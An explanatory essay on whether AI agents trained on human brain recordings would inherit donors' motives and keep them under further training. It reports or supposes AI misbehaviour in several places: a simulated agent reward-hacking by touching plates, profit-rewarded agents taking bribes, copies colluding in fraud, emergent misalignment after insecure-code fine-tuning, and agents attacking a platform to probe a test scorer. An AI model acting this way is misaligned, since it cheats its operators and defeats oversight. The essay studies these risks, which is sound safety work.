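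He also suggests less direct uses of the brain data. Signs of confidence could give a rating more weight, and signs of distress could count against an answer. Eye-tracking could help show which sentence caused a reaction.

The second proposal, chain of thought from human brain (CoTHB), concerns reasoning. People would work through problems step by step while researchers recorded regions that monitor whether a line of thought is working. The formula is similar, but the brain signal now counts against a step:

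r(x, h, z) − β log[π(z | x, h) / π₀(z | x, h)] − γB(x, h, z)

In this formula, h is the reasoning so far, z is a possible next step, B is high when brain activity suggests that the step is unreliable, and γ is the weight of this penalty. A system could continue with an approach while the signal suggested it was reliable, and otherwise try another. People may think about a hard problem for days, but nobody can stay in a scanner that long. Donoso proposes dividing long problems into short steps, though he is unsure how well lessons from short tasks would carry over.

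Donoso presents both methods as theory and reports no experiments with either, but there are some results for simpler versions of the idea. Starting in 2010, several groups have used EEG signals of reward or error to train robots. When a person sees the robot make a wrong move, the EEG picks up the brain's reaction, and the learning program treats it as a penalty. Donoso also cites a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues that used EEG to bring a language model's output closer to people's preferences in generating images. He rates the amount of existing research as low for signals of value and very low for signals of planning and control.

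If RLHB worked, it would make a model's answers more likely to produce a certain reaction in a human brain, without giving the model the mechanism that produces the reaction. The rater's brain would provide feedback, much as a customer's smile does for a waiter, who may learn what customers like whether he cares about them or just wants tips.

### Whether anyone measured motivation

None of these studies measured motivation. The vision studies measured how accurately networks classify images and how closely their errors match people's. The language studies mostly trained a small extra classifier on a model's internal activity to see what information it contained. Such a test can show that a model represents the anger in someone's voice, but not that this representation affects what the model does. Karpov and colleagues measured moral verdicts, and the Centaur study measured how well the model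 predicted people's choices.

In nearly all of these tests, the network received an input and gave an answer that had no further consequences. The tests involved no needs or goals, so a motive would not have affected the networks' scores.

The robots are a partial exception, because they act and their behaviour changes with a person's reactions. But the preference that drives the change belongs to the person wearing the EEG cap. Once she takes it off, the robot can keep its learned behaviour, but it cannot detect whether she still wants the same thing.

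## Turning a predictor of brain activity into an agent

To turn a model that forecasts brain activity into an agent, engineers have to connect its output to a body or a keyboard. The output then affects the input. For example, when the system turns its head, it sees something new. Engineers also have to make decisions that the recordings do not settle, and some of these could give the agent goals that none of the people recorded had.

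### The recipe for an embodied digital twin

The roadmap by Mineault and colleagues describes how to build such an agent. Researchers start with a sensory model, which predicts the brain's responses to sights and sounds. They then train an autoregressive model on brain activity and behaviour together, so that it predicts both what the brain will do next and how the body will move. Finally, they use this model to control a simulated body in a simulated environment and train it further there.

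The roadmap takes its standard of success from Bostrom and the philosopher Anders Sandberg. If x(t) is the state of the brain and body at time t, a simulation that starts from the state at time T₀ should satisfy:

|predicted x(t) − x(t)| < ε for all t > T₀

Here ε is the largest acceptable error. The state can include firing rates, neuromodulators, the position of the limbs, the load on each muscle, and the connectome, which holds the animal's memories. Recordings capture only part of this state, so the model may need several past moments as input instead of one. Mineault and colleagues cite Takens' theorem, which is roughly that a long enough series of measurements from one part of a deterministic system can reveal the state of the whole. Brains are noisy and recordings have gaps, so the theorem is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that recordings will reveal a donor's hidden drives.

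According to the roadmap, about 100,000 hours of brain recordings are freely available. Electrodes inside the skulls of epilepsy patients, which often record continuously for a week, supply more hours than any other method. Data on what people do are harder to get because someone in a scanner can hardly move. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute wants its model to cover how brains let us "perceive and act in the world", but the actions in its first round of experiments are mostly memory judgements and descriptions of scenes, so a controller trained on these data would have no examples of everyday physical tasks such as cooking.

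The body is usually a set of simulated bones, joints and muscles in a physics program such as MuJoCo. A virtual camera can serve as an eye, but touch and smell are much harder to simulate. Mineault and colleagues consider the body essential because a model that only predicts brain activity leaves out how behaviour changes the environment, which in turn changes what the senses receive.

That loop also makes mistakes more serious, because the controller's errors change the situations it faces next. Suppose each 50-millisecond step carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that puts the controller in a situation unlike any in the recordings. Its chance of getting through one minute without such a mistake is 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 30 per cent. A person who stumbles usually recovers, but if nobody stumbled during the recordings, the controller has no example of how to recover.

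The further training is meant to fix such gaps. It can use more examples, more imitation, or reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries different actions and rewards reinforce the ones that work. Mineault and colleagues compare it to how developers turn a language model into a chatbot, first training it to predict text and then adjusting it with example answers and human feedback.

### Where the agent's goals would come from

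An agent built this way could get its goals from tendencies copied from the donor, from a reproduction of the donor's reward system, or from the new reward that engineers choose for the final training.

Copied tendencies come closest to what people hope for when they talk about inheriting values. If the bookkeeper would refuse a bribe, and the model correctly predicts the brain activity that leads to her refusal, the agent refuses too, without an engineer having to define honesty. But the agent copies her as she was during the recordings, so a model trained on people who stayed motionless in a scanner would most likely stay motionless if given a body.

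The agent may also copy a habit without the motivation behind it. Suppose the bookkeeper goes to the canteen at one o'clock every day because she is hungry. The agent might go at one o'clock whether or not its body needs food, and might not look elsewhere if the canteen is closed. To seek food when its body needs it, the agent would need a working hunger of its own. It might learn this from recordings that covered many meals in many places, but existing recordings fall far short of that.

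Reproducing the reward system would address this directly. The roadmap lists inferring the brain's reward functions as a separate proposal. Its methods include comparing related species and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain someone's behaviour. An agent with a good reproduction of the bookkeeper's reward system would value food more when its energy was low, and would learn from disappointment much as she does. Of the three agents, this one would most plausibly have a motivation of its own.

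But it would not necessarily have *her* motivations. If Byrnes is right, an adult's values consist largely of links between concepts and innate reactions, which form over many years. An agent with the bookkeeper's innate rewards but without those links would be more like a baby with her temperament than like her. Whether it grew up to be honest would depend on how its makers raised it. If engineers also tried to copy the links from recordings, any errors would affect what the agent learned afterwards.

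An agent with a simulated reward system can also learn shortcuts. Its hunger is a number in a program, and training strengthens whatever lowers that number. If a fault in the simulator counts touching a plate as eating, the agent will learn to touch plates. People have a similar weakness, as the patients who gambled while taking dopamine agonists show, but they live in the physical world, where they usually can't exploit faults like the simulator's.

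The new reward in the final training has nothing to do with the donor unless engineers design it that way. They might reward the agent for keeping its balance, or for finishing a company's accounts. To keep it from changing too much, they can add a penalty like the last term in Donoso's formula. For a single choice between accepting and refusing a bribe, the policy that scores best under such a penalty has a simple form:

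new odds of accepting = old odds × e^(Δr/β)

Here Δr is the extra reward for accepting and β is the weight of the penalty. If the bookkeeper would accept 1 per cent of the time, the old odds are 0.01/0.99. Suppose the reward is the company's profit, and the bribe raises it by 1 unit. The agent then accepts 2.7 per cent of the time with β = 1, 60 per cent with β = 0.2, and 99.6 per cent with β = 0.1. The donor's honesty biases the agent against bribes, but a large enough reward outweighs that bias.

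If the reward is for balance, accepting the bribe earns nothing extra, so Δr is zero and, by the formula, the agent stays as honest as before. In real training, the same parameters may affect both balance and honesty, so values could drift even when the reward doesn't conflict with them. Still, teaching an agent to climb stairs is different from rewarding it for results that a scrupulous person would sometimes forgo.

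People want agents to do work well beyond what donors did while researchers recorded them. The further the job is from the recordings, the more the agent has to learn from the final reward, and the less its goals depend on the donor. The agent could keep the donor's turns of phrase and her habit of hesitating before she answers while pursuing whatever the company rewarded. Customers who recognised her manner might then trust the agent more than they should.

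### A virtual rat that learned from movements

The best-known embodied model of a mammal shows that the control of movement can be quite separate from the reasons for moving. For an early version, *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (Merel et al., 2019) trained a simulated rodent on four tasks. The rodent's goals came entirely from its designers, who chose the tasks and the rewards.

*A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues, 2024) describes a more advanced version. The researchers tracked real rats' movements and trained a network to make a simulated rat's body move the same way, using reinforcement learning with higher rewards for closer imitation. They also recorded neurons in the rats' motor cortex and in the part of the striatum that helps control movement. The network's activity predicted the activity of these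 neurons better than the rats' measured movements did.

In 2025, Aldarondo and colleagues corrected a software bug that had excluded many usable neurons from their analysis. The new analysis covers 2,654 neurons in the striatum and 1,177 in the motor cortex, up from 1,249 and 843. They report that the results did not change.

The researchers used the brain recordings only for comparison, not to train the network. It came to resemble the rats' control circuits because it had to solve much the same problem with much the same body. This is good evidence for Mineault and colleagues' suggestion that a realistic body narrows the range of solutions a network can learn. It also suggests that, for control of movement, a body and a record of behaviour may provide much of what people expect to get from brain data.

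A real rat may cross its cage because it is thirsty, but the virtual rat crosses because it is rewarded for imitating the real one, and moving the water bottle would not change that reward. Bence Ölveczky, one of the researchers, has said that a next step might be to let the virtual rat solve tasks by itself. Someone would then have to choose its goals.

### A virtual fly built from its wiring

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems announced a simulated fruit fly whose brain model is based on anatomy rather than trained to predict recorded activity. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the model has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, with connections taken from electron microscope images. The brain model comes from a 2024 *Nature* paper by Philip Shiu, now at Eon, and his colleagues, and the body is an existing simulation from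 a Swiss university. Futurism describes a video in which the fly stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl.

The underlying brain model uses simple neurons that add up their inputs, which gradually leak away, and fire when the total is high enough. When Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons that sense sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and are needed to start feeding. So a copy of the wiring can preserve a tendency to feed on sugar, even though nobody recorded the tendency or rewarded it. No model trained on recordings of brain activity has shown a comparable result.

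The tendency is not yet hunger, though. A fly that has just fed loses interest in sugar, but a simulation that runs in a single state would respond to the hundredth drop as it did to the first, unless its makers added a mechanism for satiety. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review article, describes this type of simulation as a twin of the wiring in one state, not of the living brain, which has neuromodulators and can change. Researchers also have to infer whether each connection excites or inhibits, and they estimate its strength from the number of synapses.

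The link between brain and body is a further reason for caution. A connectome of the brain does not specify how hard each simulated muscle should pull, so researchers have to add the missing steps. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a *C. elegans* worm to the simulated body of a fly. They fed signals from the fly's senses to the worm's neurons and used reinforcement learning to train a separate network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs. They call the combination "biologically meaningless" and warn that realistic behaviour does not require a realistic brain.

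This doesn't show that Eon's fly has the same fault. Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder, says the emulated brain's own activity drives the fly's behaviour, not a reinforcement learning policy imitating biology. But when The Decoder reported the announcement, Eon had published code for the brain model and not for its connection to the body, the part outsiders would most want to check. Wissner-Gross also says that moving to a mouse is a question "of scale, not of kind". That seems premature while it is unclear how much of the fly's behaviour the wiring explains.

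The sphinx is a more direct warning for models trained on brain recordings, because the roadmap also allows reinforcement learning after the brain model has a body. Freezing the model of the bookkeeper's brain and training only the network that connects it to a keyboard would not be enough to protect her values. If the connecting network were rewarded for profit, it could learn to type "yes" in response to brain activity that would lead the bookkeeper herself to refuse. Engineers could test how much her brain model contributes by replacing it with a scrambled one and training the connecting network again. If the new agent behaved just as well, the original brain model had contributed little.

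### Whether motives need a body

Bing Wen Brunton, a University of Washington biologist and co-creator of the sphinx, debated Patrick Mineault, the roadmap's lead author, in *The Journal of Neuroscience* on 11 November 2026. The Transmitter reports that they argued over whether accurate predictors of brain activity can also explain the brain, and whether explaining it requires a model of the body.

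Brunton and Mineault both see value in simulated bodies. Brunton's sphinx paper says that virtual animals can powerfully complement experiments if their parts and connections have a sound basis in biology. Mineault's roadmap argues for including a body because a predictor alone leaves out the consequences of action. But they judge models by different standards. Good behavior could be enough to make a twin useful to an engineer, but a biologist learns nothing from the sphinx even though it behaves well.

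*Breaking the jar*, an essay in The Transmitter in favour of modelling bodies, gives an example of what a brain-only account can miss. A dead trout sways in a current and then surges upstream towards a rock, and its movement comes entirely from the way its flexible body interacts with the swirling water. A network trained to reproduce swimming might therefore work quite differently from a fish's brain. Movement can also mislead observers about motives, since anyone who didn't know the trout was dead would probably think it wanted to get upstream.

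The case for modelling the body is strong for bodily motives such as hunger, tiredness, pain and thirst, which all depend on the body's condition. *Computational neuroethology*, a 2026 editorial, lists internal state and the consequences of earlier actions among the influences on natural behaviour that neural activity alone cannot explain. Yet the essay in The Transmitter describes most published body models as little more than skeletons. It also raises, half seriously, the question of how urgent it is to connect a model of the bladder to one of the striatum. A model of a skeleton with muscles can help a controller learn to walk, but it leaves out the stomach and so cannot represent how an empty stomach contributes to hunger.

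An agent may not need a full set of simulated organs to have motives. The hypothalamus responds to the signals that reach it, so a variable representing the hormone ghrelin could replace a stomach if it rose with time and fell after meals. The variable and the agent's actions must affect each other, so a few well-chosen variables could support a motive better than a perfect copy of the human skeleton.

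Honesty and concern for strangers depend less obviously on the body, but a person's sympathy for someone in pain may come partly from having been in pain herself, and her caution may come partly from being easy to injure. Recordings of a donor's brain could carry traces of this sympathy and caution. It is uncertain whether the agent would keep them without any pain or injury of its own. A company that wants an agent to do its accounts has little reason to pay for a simulated body that can get hungry or hurt, since the work doesn't require one.

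## Whether values stay stable under new conditions and further learning

An agent that starts out with the bookkeeper's honesty might not keep it. Its own mistakes or a change in circumstances could put it in situations the recordings do not cover. If it continues to learn, its values could change along with its skills.

### How small errors build up

In imitation learning, a machine learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much harm small errors can do. If an imitator has a probability ε of choosing wrongly at each step, measured in the situations that the expert encountered, then over T steps:

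imitator's cost ≤ expert's cost + εT²

The cost of each step lies between 0 and 1. T is squared because an error can lead to a situation that the expert never demonstrated, where the imitator may keep making errors until the end. If each error affected only the step where it occurred, the extra cost would be about εT.

At the error rate in the simulated body example, 0.001, the chance of completing a task of 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds, without any errors is about 37 per cent if errors are independent. The bound allows an extra loss of 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000, which is already the maximum possible loss over 1,000 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing. The same is true for any error rate ε once the task is 1/ε steps long.

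A bound this loose doesn't mean that the agent will fail. An informal calculation in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a better idea of what to expect. The chance that the first error comes at step t is ε(1−ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and an imitator that never recovers wastes the remaining T − t + 1 steps. With the same numbers as before, it wastes an average of about 368 steps out of 1,000, compared with one for an imitator that recovers at once from every error.

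The ability to recover from mistakes therefore matters far more than one would expect from the error rate alone. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes DAgger, a method for teaching this ability. The imitator acts, the expert shows what she would have done in each situation it reached, and the imitator retrains with her answers added to the data. Ross and his colleagues used DAgger to train programs to drive in a racing game and play Super Mario Bros.

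New brain recordings could help with some mistakes made by a model trained on a bookkeeper's brain activity. If the model made errors in a client's accounts, researchers could give those accounts to the bookkeeper and record her brain while she corrected them. But the model may also drift into a pattern of brain activity that no person has ever had, and researchers have no way to put her brain into that pattern to see how it would recover.

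Later theoretical work gives more reason for hope in some cases. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed imitators trained on log-probabilities, as autoregressive models typically are. They proved that longer tasks need not require more demonstrations, as long as the total possible reward stays fixed and the network can reproduce the expert exactly with some setting of its parameters. In their experiments with a simulated walking body and an Atari game, performance did not decline as the tasks got longer.

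It is doubtful whether a brain meets these conditions. A transformer may be unable to reproduce one exactly, whatever its parameters. Foster and colleagues also found that quadratic growth can return when the expert's choices vary at random and every step adds to the possible reward. A donor's brain will appear random to a model that has data on only part of it.

The theory is less encouraging for agents with simulated bodies, because the force of a muscle can take any value in a range. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an imitator's errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the body and its surroundings tend to damp out disturbances. The result covers imitators that respond smoothly to the current state, with at most a simple kind of random variation. Imitators that committed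 to several actions at a time did better in the paper's simulations. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough variety of situations largely avoid the problem, but recordings of people lying still in a scanner include very little variety of movement.

Brain models' predictions quickly diverge from real brain activity when the models run on their own output. When Minnick and colleagues tested seven networks this way on a recording from a mouse, the correlation between predicted and real activity fell to nearly zero within about ten steps, or half a second, for most of them. *BrainVista* (2026) describes a fairer test on human data, in which an fMRI model keeps receiving the film the person watched while its own predictions replace the brain data. Outside input like the film should slow the build-up of errors, though the model still has to rely on its own estimate of the viewer's state.

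A model's activity can diverge from a person's brain activity without the model losing that person's character. Similarly, a climate model cannot predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year, but it can still produce wet winters and dry summers. Even two perfect copies of the bookkeeper would soon have different brain activity, yet both might refuse the same bribe. Whether the model keeps her values depends on whether, after hours of running, its activity still responds to events as hers would. A correlation with one real recording cannot show this.

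### Conditions in which no donor has lived

These mathematical results all assume that the imitator faces the same task as the expert, but a working agent would face conditions in which nobody has ever recorded a donor's brain activity.

A model trained on a bookkeeper's brain activity might, for example, be one of 1,000 copies. The bookkeeper would lose her reputation if she stole. A copy that runs for an hour before its owner deletes it has no reputation to protect, and it might reason that one small fraud would hardly matter if the other copies were honest. If all the copies reasoned this way, they would all commit the fraud.

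An agent trained on a bookkeeper's brain activity but running 100 times faster than a person would experience a colleague's one-minute pause as an hour and forty minutes. The bookkeeper learned patience and friendship among people who answer her in seconds. Without a body, the agent would also never get tired enough to stop work, and it would never eat lunch with the people whose money it handled. If it became powerful, nobody could dismiss it. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an online essay, warns that an uploaded person would be both very powerful and "disconnected from humanity".

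That warning concerns faithful emulations, and nobody knows how a person would cope with such a life. An emulation would at least have the donor's own resources, such as her shame and her habit of asking a friend for advice. A recording-trained model has only what it learned from the conditions that researchers recorded, so it might not react as she would. Even if it did, it might become corrupt, because she might too if nobody could stop her. Better recordings would make the model more likely to react as she would, including by becoming corrupt.

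Researchers could record people in milder versions of these conditions, perhaps while they control other volunteers' payments or after they spend a week alone. This would be more informative than more recordings of people watching *Friends*. But a week alone is still far from a hundred subjective years, and being copied has no milder version that researchers could record.

### Why recordings reveal little about learning

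The bookkeeper's own values also have to stay stable as she learns, since her synapses change every day. A few hours of recordings show her brain's activity, but not the rules by which her synapses change. If her response to pastries weakens during a session, a synapse may have changed, she may be full, or the scanner's signal may have drifted.

Her values may seem stable because something keeps correcting them. Let v be the strength of her honesty on a scale where v₀ = 1 is the level that her drives and her friends push her towards. Small temptations wear it down by p each day, and correction closes a fraction k of the gap:

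v(t+1) = v(t) − p + k(v₀ − v(t))

If p = 0.001 and k = 0.05, her honesty settles at 1 − 0.001/0.05 = 0.98, where the wear and the correction cancel out. Without the correction, it would fall from 0.98 to zero in 980 days.

Researchers who scanned her this month and next would find 0.98 both times. A model with no wear and no correction would fit their recordings equally well, so they could learn that her honesty was stable but very little about what kept it stable. To estimate k, they would need to watch her become less honest and then recover, and few volunteers are likely to do that during a scheduled study.

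In people, both their own feelings and other people's reactions plausibly correct their values. A bookkeeper may feel guilty about an inflated expense claim, or notice that a colleague has gone quiet. If Byrnes is right that the brain keeps the links behind a person's values only while they help to predict her innate reactions, her honesty depends on continuing to feel real guilt and meet real disapproval long after childhood.

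### Three designs for an agent that has to learn

The simplest design freezes the model's parameters when training ends. The agent's experiences then can't change its values, though its behaviour can still go wrong in unfamiliar situations or as its errors build up. Cohen and Hutter's argument for the safety of imitators supports this design better than the others, because a frozen model only imitates.

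The drawback is that the agent cannot learn much. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes imagines training a language model on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then giving it a textbook on the subject. He predicts that the model would fail to build on the ideas, because each new concept depends on others and the model has to work them all out again for every word it writes. Nobody has run the experiment. A commenter replies that training could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself, which would let it build up new concepts step by step.

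If Byrnes is right, freezing a model is a problem for its values as well as its mathematics. For example, an agent with 1,000 copies might have to work out whether one copy's promise binds the others. The bookkeeper has never needed a view about that, but she could develop one over months of argument, as people did about copyright and privacy. A frozen model would have to rely on the concepts it already had.

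A second design lets the agent keep learning by gradient descent. This would make the agent much more useful, but gradient descent gives no special protection to the parameters that make it honest. Its values could therefore drift for as long as it was in use, just as they could during training with a new reward.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes a hypothetical, imperfect emulation that behaves just like a human for 30 seconds at a time but learns by inhuman rules, so it gradually becomes more alien. The essay argues that developers weaken the case for an emulation's safety whenever they fill a gap in their knowledge by training for performance, because useful algorithms are easier to find than human ones. The argument applies more strongly to a model trained on brain recordings, because almost all of it is built by filling gaps this way. The gradual change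 would also be hard to detect, since most demonstrations last longer than 30 seconds but are far shorter than a career.

In the third design, researchers try to recover the brain's own plasticity rules, which govern how experience changes synapses. They might write down a family of possible rules with unknown parameters, then search for the values that best reproduce how a donor's brain activity changes over weeks. An agent that learned by the right rules could change its mind much as the donor would.

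The search for a learning algorithm is daunting. Byrnes notes that even ambitious searches have covered a space of only about 100 bits, equivalent to 100 yes-or-no choices, which is tiny compared with the code of a real learning algorithm. Neuroscientists could narrow the search using what they know about synapses, and they could watch synapses change in animal experiments. But *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* points out that some of these changes take hours or days and involve the shape of neurons and the activity of their genes. Electrical recordings do not measure either directly.

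An agent that copies a person's learning rules but lacks the drives that feed them could lose values that a frozen model, which no longer learns, would keep. Say the agent predicts a shame of 10 whenever it considers keeping a lost wallet, and each time it keeps one, it corrects that prediction by a tenth of the error. A person who kept the wallet would feel ashamed, which would confirm the prediction. An agent with no hypothalamus, or any substitute for one, would receive a shame signal of zero. After keeping 20 wallets, it would predict a shame of 10 × 0.9²⁰, or about 1.2, while a frozen model would still predict 10.

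If the model has working drives and decent people around it, this design comes closest to preserving what makes a person trustworthy over a lifetime. It would also tolerate some error. In the earlier example, estimating k as 0.04 instead of 0.05 would make honesty settle at 0.975 instead of 0.98. Missing the correction altogether would be a much more serious mistake.

### What happened to language models

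Nobody has yet trained a brain model to act and then let it learn for long enough to see whether its values change. Language models offer some indirect evidence, because they also start by learning to imitate people and are then trained further.

The most relevant finding is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions about other subjects around 20 per cent of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to those questions.

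In one control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class. The fine-tuned model learned to write much the same code as in the main experiment, but for an innocent purpose, and it did not become hostile. This suggests that the traits a model carries into other situations depend on what kind of character would behave as the examples do. A bookkeeping agent that learned to hide costs from auditors might therefore become less honest with everybody, while one that learned to hide presents from a client's children might not.

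In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) later examined why some answers change more than others. They describe the effect as broad "yet uneven" across questions. They found that a model's internal activity in response to a question, measured before the narrow training, could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The training also shifted the model's activity in similar directions for the training examples and for unrelated questions. When they varied the learning schedule, they found no convincing case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere.

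For a brain-trained agent, this would mean that the imitation stage still matters after further training, because it affects which values persist. Developers also could not rely on a gentler training schedule to preserve the agent's values.

Further training may also leave a system with motives its developers did not intend. For example, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how a program scored their test, rather than to steal the answers.

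The analogy with brain models has several weaknesses. A little training may be enough to make a language model act like one of the many villains in its training text, and a model trained on the brain activity of 25 volunteers watching television has fewer villains to imitate. Chatbots also get much of their good behaviour from training after the imitation stage, and emergent misalignment may undo that later training more than it undoes what the model learned from human writing. A disposition that a brain model learned from every hour of its recordings might be harder to remove.

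Betley and colleagues also deliberately chose harmful examples, whereas most office work is harmless. Their results are good evidence that narrow training can have broad effects on an imitator, but much weaker evidence about how often ordinary learning would spoil the values it copied from a donor.

### People change too

One reply is that human values drift too. The bookkeeper may be more cautious at 50 than she was at 25, and some honest people become corrupt after a promotion. We trust people anyway, so it seems unfair to demand that an agent never change. Some change is desirable, since a person who could not revise her views would never outgrow her prejudices.

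This is a good answer to anyone who insists on perfectly constant values, but it is less reassuring about how an agent's values are likely to drift. As a person's values change, guilt, friends and the law tend to limit the drift. The second design has no equivalent unless engineers build one.

Speed and copying would make a change in values more dangerous in an AI agent than in a person. At 100 times human speed, an agent would have a year's worth of experience in less than four days, so its colleagues would have little time to notice a change. If 1,000 human bookkeepers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupt in a given year, about ten will do so, and the 990 honest ones may catch them. If the 1,000 are instead copies of one agent that all receive the same updates, there is a 99 per cent chance that none becomes corrupt and a 1 per cent chance that they all do. The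 expected number is still ten, but if the copies do become corrupt, no honest ones remain to report the others.

### Anchoring and resetting

Engineers can save a version of a model and restore it later, which isn't possible with a person. They can also limit how much a model changes as it learns, either by penalizing answers that differ from the original model's or by mixing the donor's brain recordings into the new training data.

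Resetting works well against errors that build up over time. In the calculation with 1,000 steps, an imitator that stayed lost after its first error wasted about 368 of them. If engineers returned it to a familiar situation every 100 steps, it would waste about 49. But they can reset the agent much more easily than its surroundings. If it has accepted a bribe, the money is still in the account after the reset, so the restored agent starts in a situation that the honest bookkeeper never got herself into.

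Resetting a model's parameters also erases whatever it has learned since the last saved version. Engineers could undo only the harmful lessons if they could tell them apart from the useful ones. OpenAI researchers found some encouraging evidence in a 2025 follow-up to the work on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a misaligned language model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour. But they knew the model was misaligned because they had made it so. A company whose agent slowly became a little less scrupulous might notice the higher profits but not the change in the agent's behaviour.

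An anchor needs no such detection because it acts all the time. But an anchor strong enough to withstand a large reward may also prevent the agent from learning much, which brings back the drawbacks of freezing. Anchors work best in situations like the recorded ones, where the original model's answers are trustworthy. If the original never learned what the bookkeeper would do as one of 1,000 copies, its answer is a guess, and the anchor holds the agent to that guess.

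## How to test for human motivations in a brain-trained model

Anchoring or resetting an agent preserves good values only if the original model had them. To find out, researchers need tests that distinguish having a motivation from accurately describing one. It also matters whether the model copied the motivation from the donor. An agent might look for food when its energy runs low because an engineer wrote a rule for hunger. That agent would have a motive, but not an inherited one.

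### Predicting unseen activity

The usual test of a brain model is how well it predicts recordings kept out of its training. A model without human motives can still score well on this test, because moments that depend on a particular motive may contribute very little to the average score. A model that had copied a motive should also predict how brain activity changes as that motive gets stronger or weaker.

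A further problem is that a network could predict the activity of many of a worm's neurons from its movements, without representing why the worm moves. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a *C. elegans* worm moves, using neural recordings withheld from training. The model relies on an earlier finding that a worm's behaviour alone gives a good approximation of its neural activity.

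The test is more demanding if researchers withhold every recording from one condition, such as hunger. A model whose hunger level is fixed would then make errors that might not show up if recordings were withheld at random. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls for tests that go beyond predicting activity to include behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances.

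### The embodied Turing test

In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) proposes a version for animals. A robot or simulated animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the living animal's. For example, an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. Zador and colleagues suggest starting with simple animals such as worms and working up to primates. They thought no AI system at the time was close to passing.

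Mineault and colleagues point out that a virtual beaver doesn't have to do exactly what a real beaver did on a particular day, as long as it behaves as beavers do. If it had a beaver's motives, it should also respond like a beaver when circumstances change. For example, a judge could make a hole in each animal's dam and compare how the real and simulated beavers react.

An alien predictor could still pass this test, because the judges see only behaviour. For example, the simulated fly with a worm's wiring walked very much like a real fly. Zador and colleagues note how easily people mistake a language model's fluency for intelligence. They designed their test to encourage progress in physical skills, so it would need some changes to test motives well.

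A model can match an animal's average behaviour without sharing its motivations. Suppose a mouse is hungry half the time, and spends 38 per cent of its time eating when hungry and 2 per cent when full. Overall, it eats 20 per cent of the time. A simulated mouse that eats at random 20 per cent of the time would match this average, even though hunger doesn't affect when it eats. Researchers would therefore have to compare hungry and full periods separately.

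Mineault and colleagues suggest that programs trained on human verdicts could judge many more simulations than people can. But they warn that, under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimise for it. For example, a virtual beaver trained to satisfy such a program might learn to exploit the program's mistakes.

### Outcome devaluation

Animal psychologists have a more direct test of motivation, called outcome devaluation, which checks whether an animal stops working for a reward that has lost its value. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) taught mice to press a lever for a chocolate- or vanilla-flavoured drink. Before each test, a mouse could drink as much of one flavour as it liked for 45 minutes. It then had ten minutes with the lever, which no longer produced drink.

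Each mouse took the test twice, once after filling up on the flavour it had worked for and once after filling up on the other flavour. This controlled for the effect of simply being full. The score is:

presses after the earned flavour / total presses in both tests

A mouse that pressed 20 times after the earned flavour and 60 times after the other would score 0.25. A score of 0.5 means the drink's loss of value did not affect how much the mouse pressed.

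The lever gives no drink during the test because a mouse that tasted the drink again could learn that pressing was no longer worthwhile. Without that experience, it has to connect the lever with the drink and the drink with its current value. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* describes a version in which rats choose between two actions that used to produce different foods. Afterwards, the researchers offer both foods to check that the rats want one of them less than before. A simulated animal would need the same check, because changing a variable called "fullness" might not affect what it eats.

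Mice that had spent two days on the final training schedule pressed less for the devalued drink, but mice that had spent seven days on it did not, which suggests that their pressing had become a habit. When Manusky and colleagues suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in habits, the seven-day group became sensitive to the drink's value again. A model that had copied this system should also become less sensitive to a reward's value with practice, and regain that sensitivity when researchers silence its counterpart of that region.

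An alien predictor could pass the basic test if its training data included animals that had eaten their fill, because it could learn that such animals press less. Researchers would have to leave those sessions out of the training data. Failing the test is also ambiguous, since a normal mouse fails after enough practice. If an agent trained on the bookkeeper's brain activity still went to the canteen at one o'clock after an early lunch, researchers should check whether the bookkeeper does the same.

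### Changing a need

Researchers can also change the animal's needs without changing the reward, and salt is especially useful for this. Rats normally avoid very salty food but seek it when their bodies are short of sodium, and *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* notes that they do so even the first time they are deficient.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes experiments in which rats had learned to associate a bitter or sour taste with salt. When they became short of sodium for the first time, they sought out and drank the bitter or sour liquid, although it contained no salt. They had never tasted salt in that state, so they could not have learned from experience that it was now worth having.

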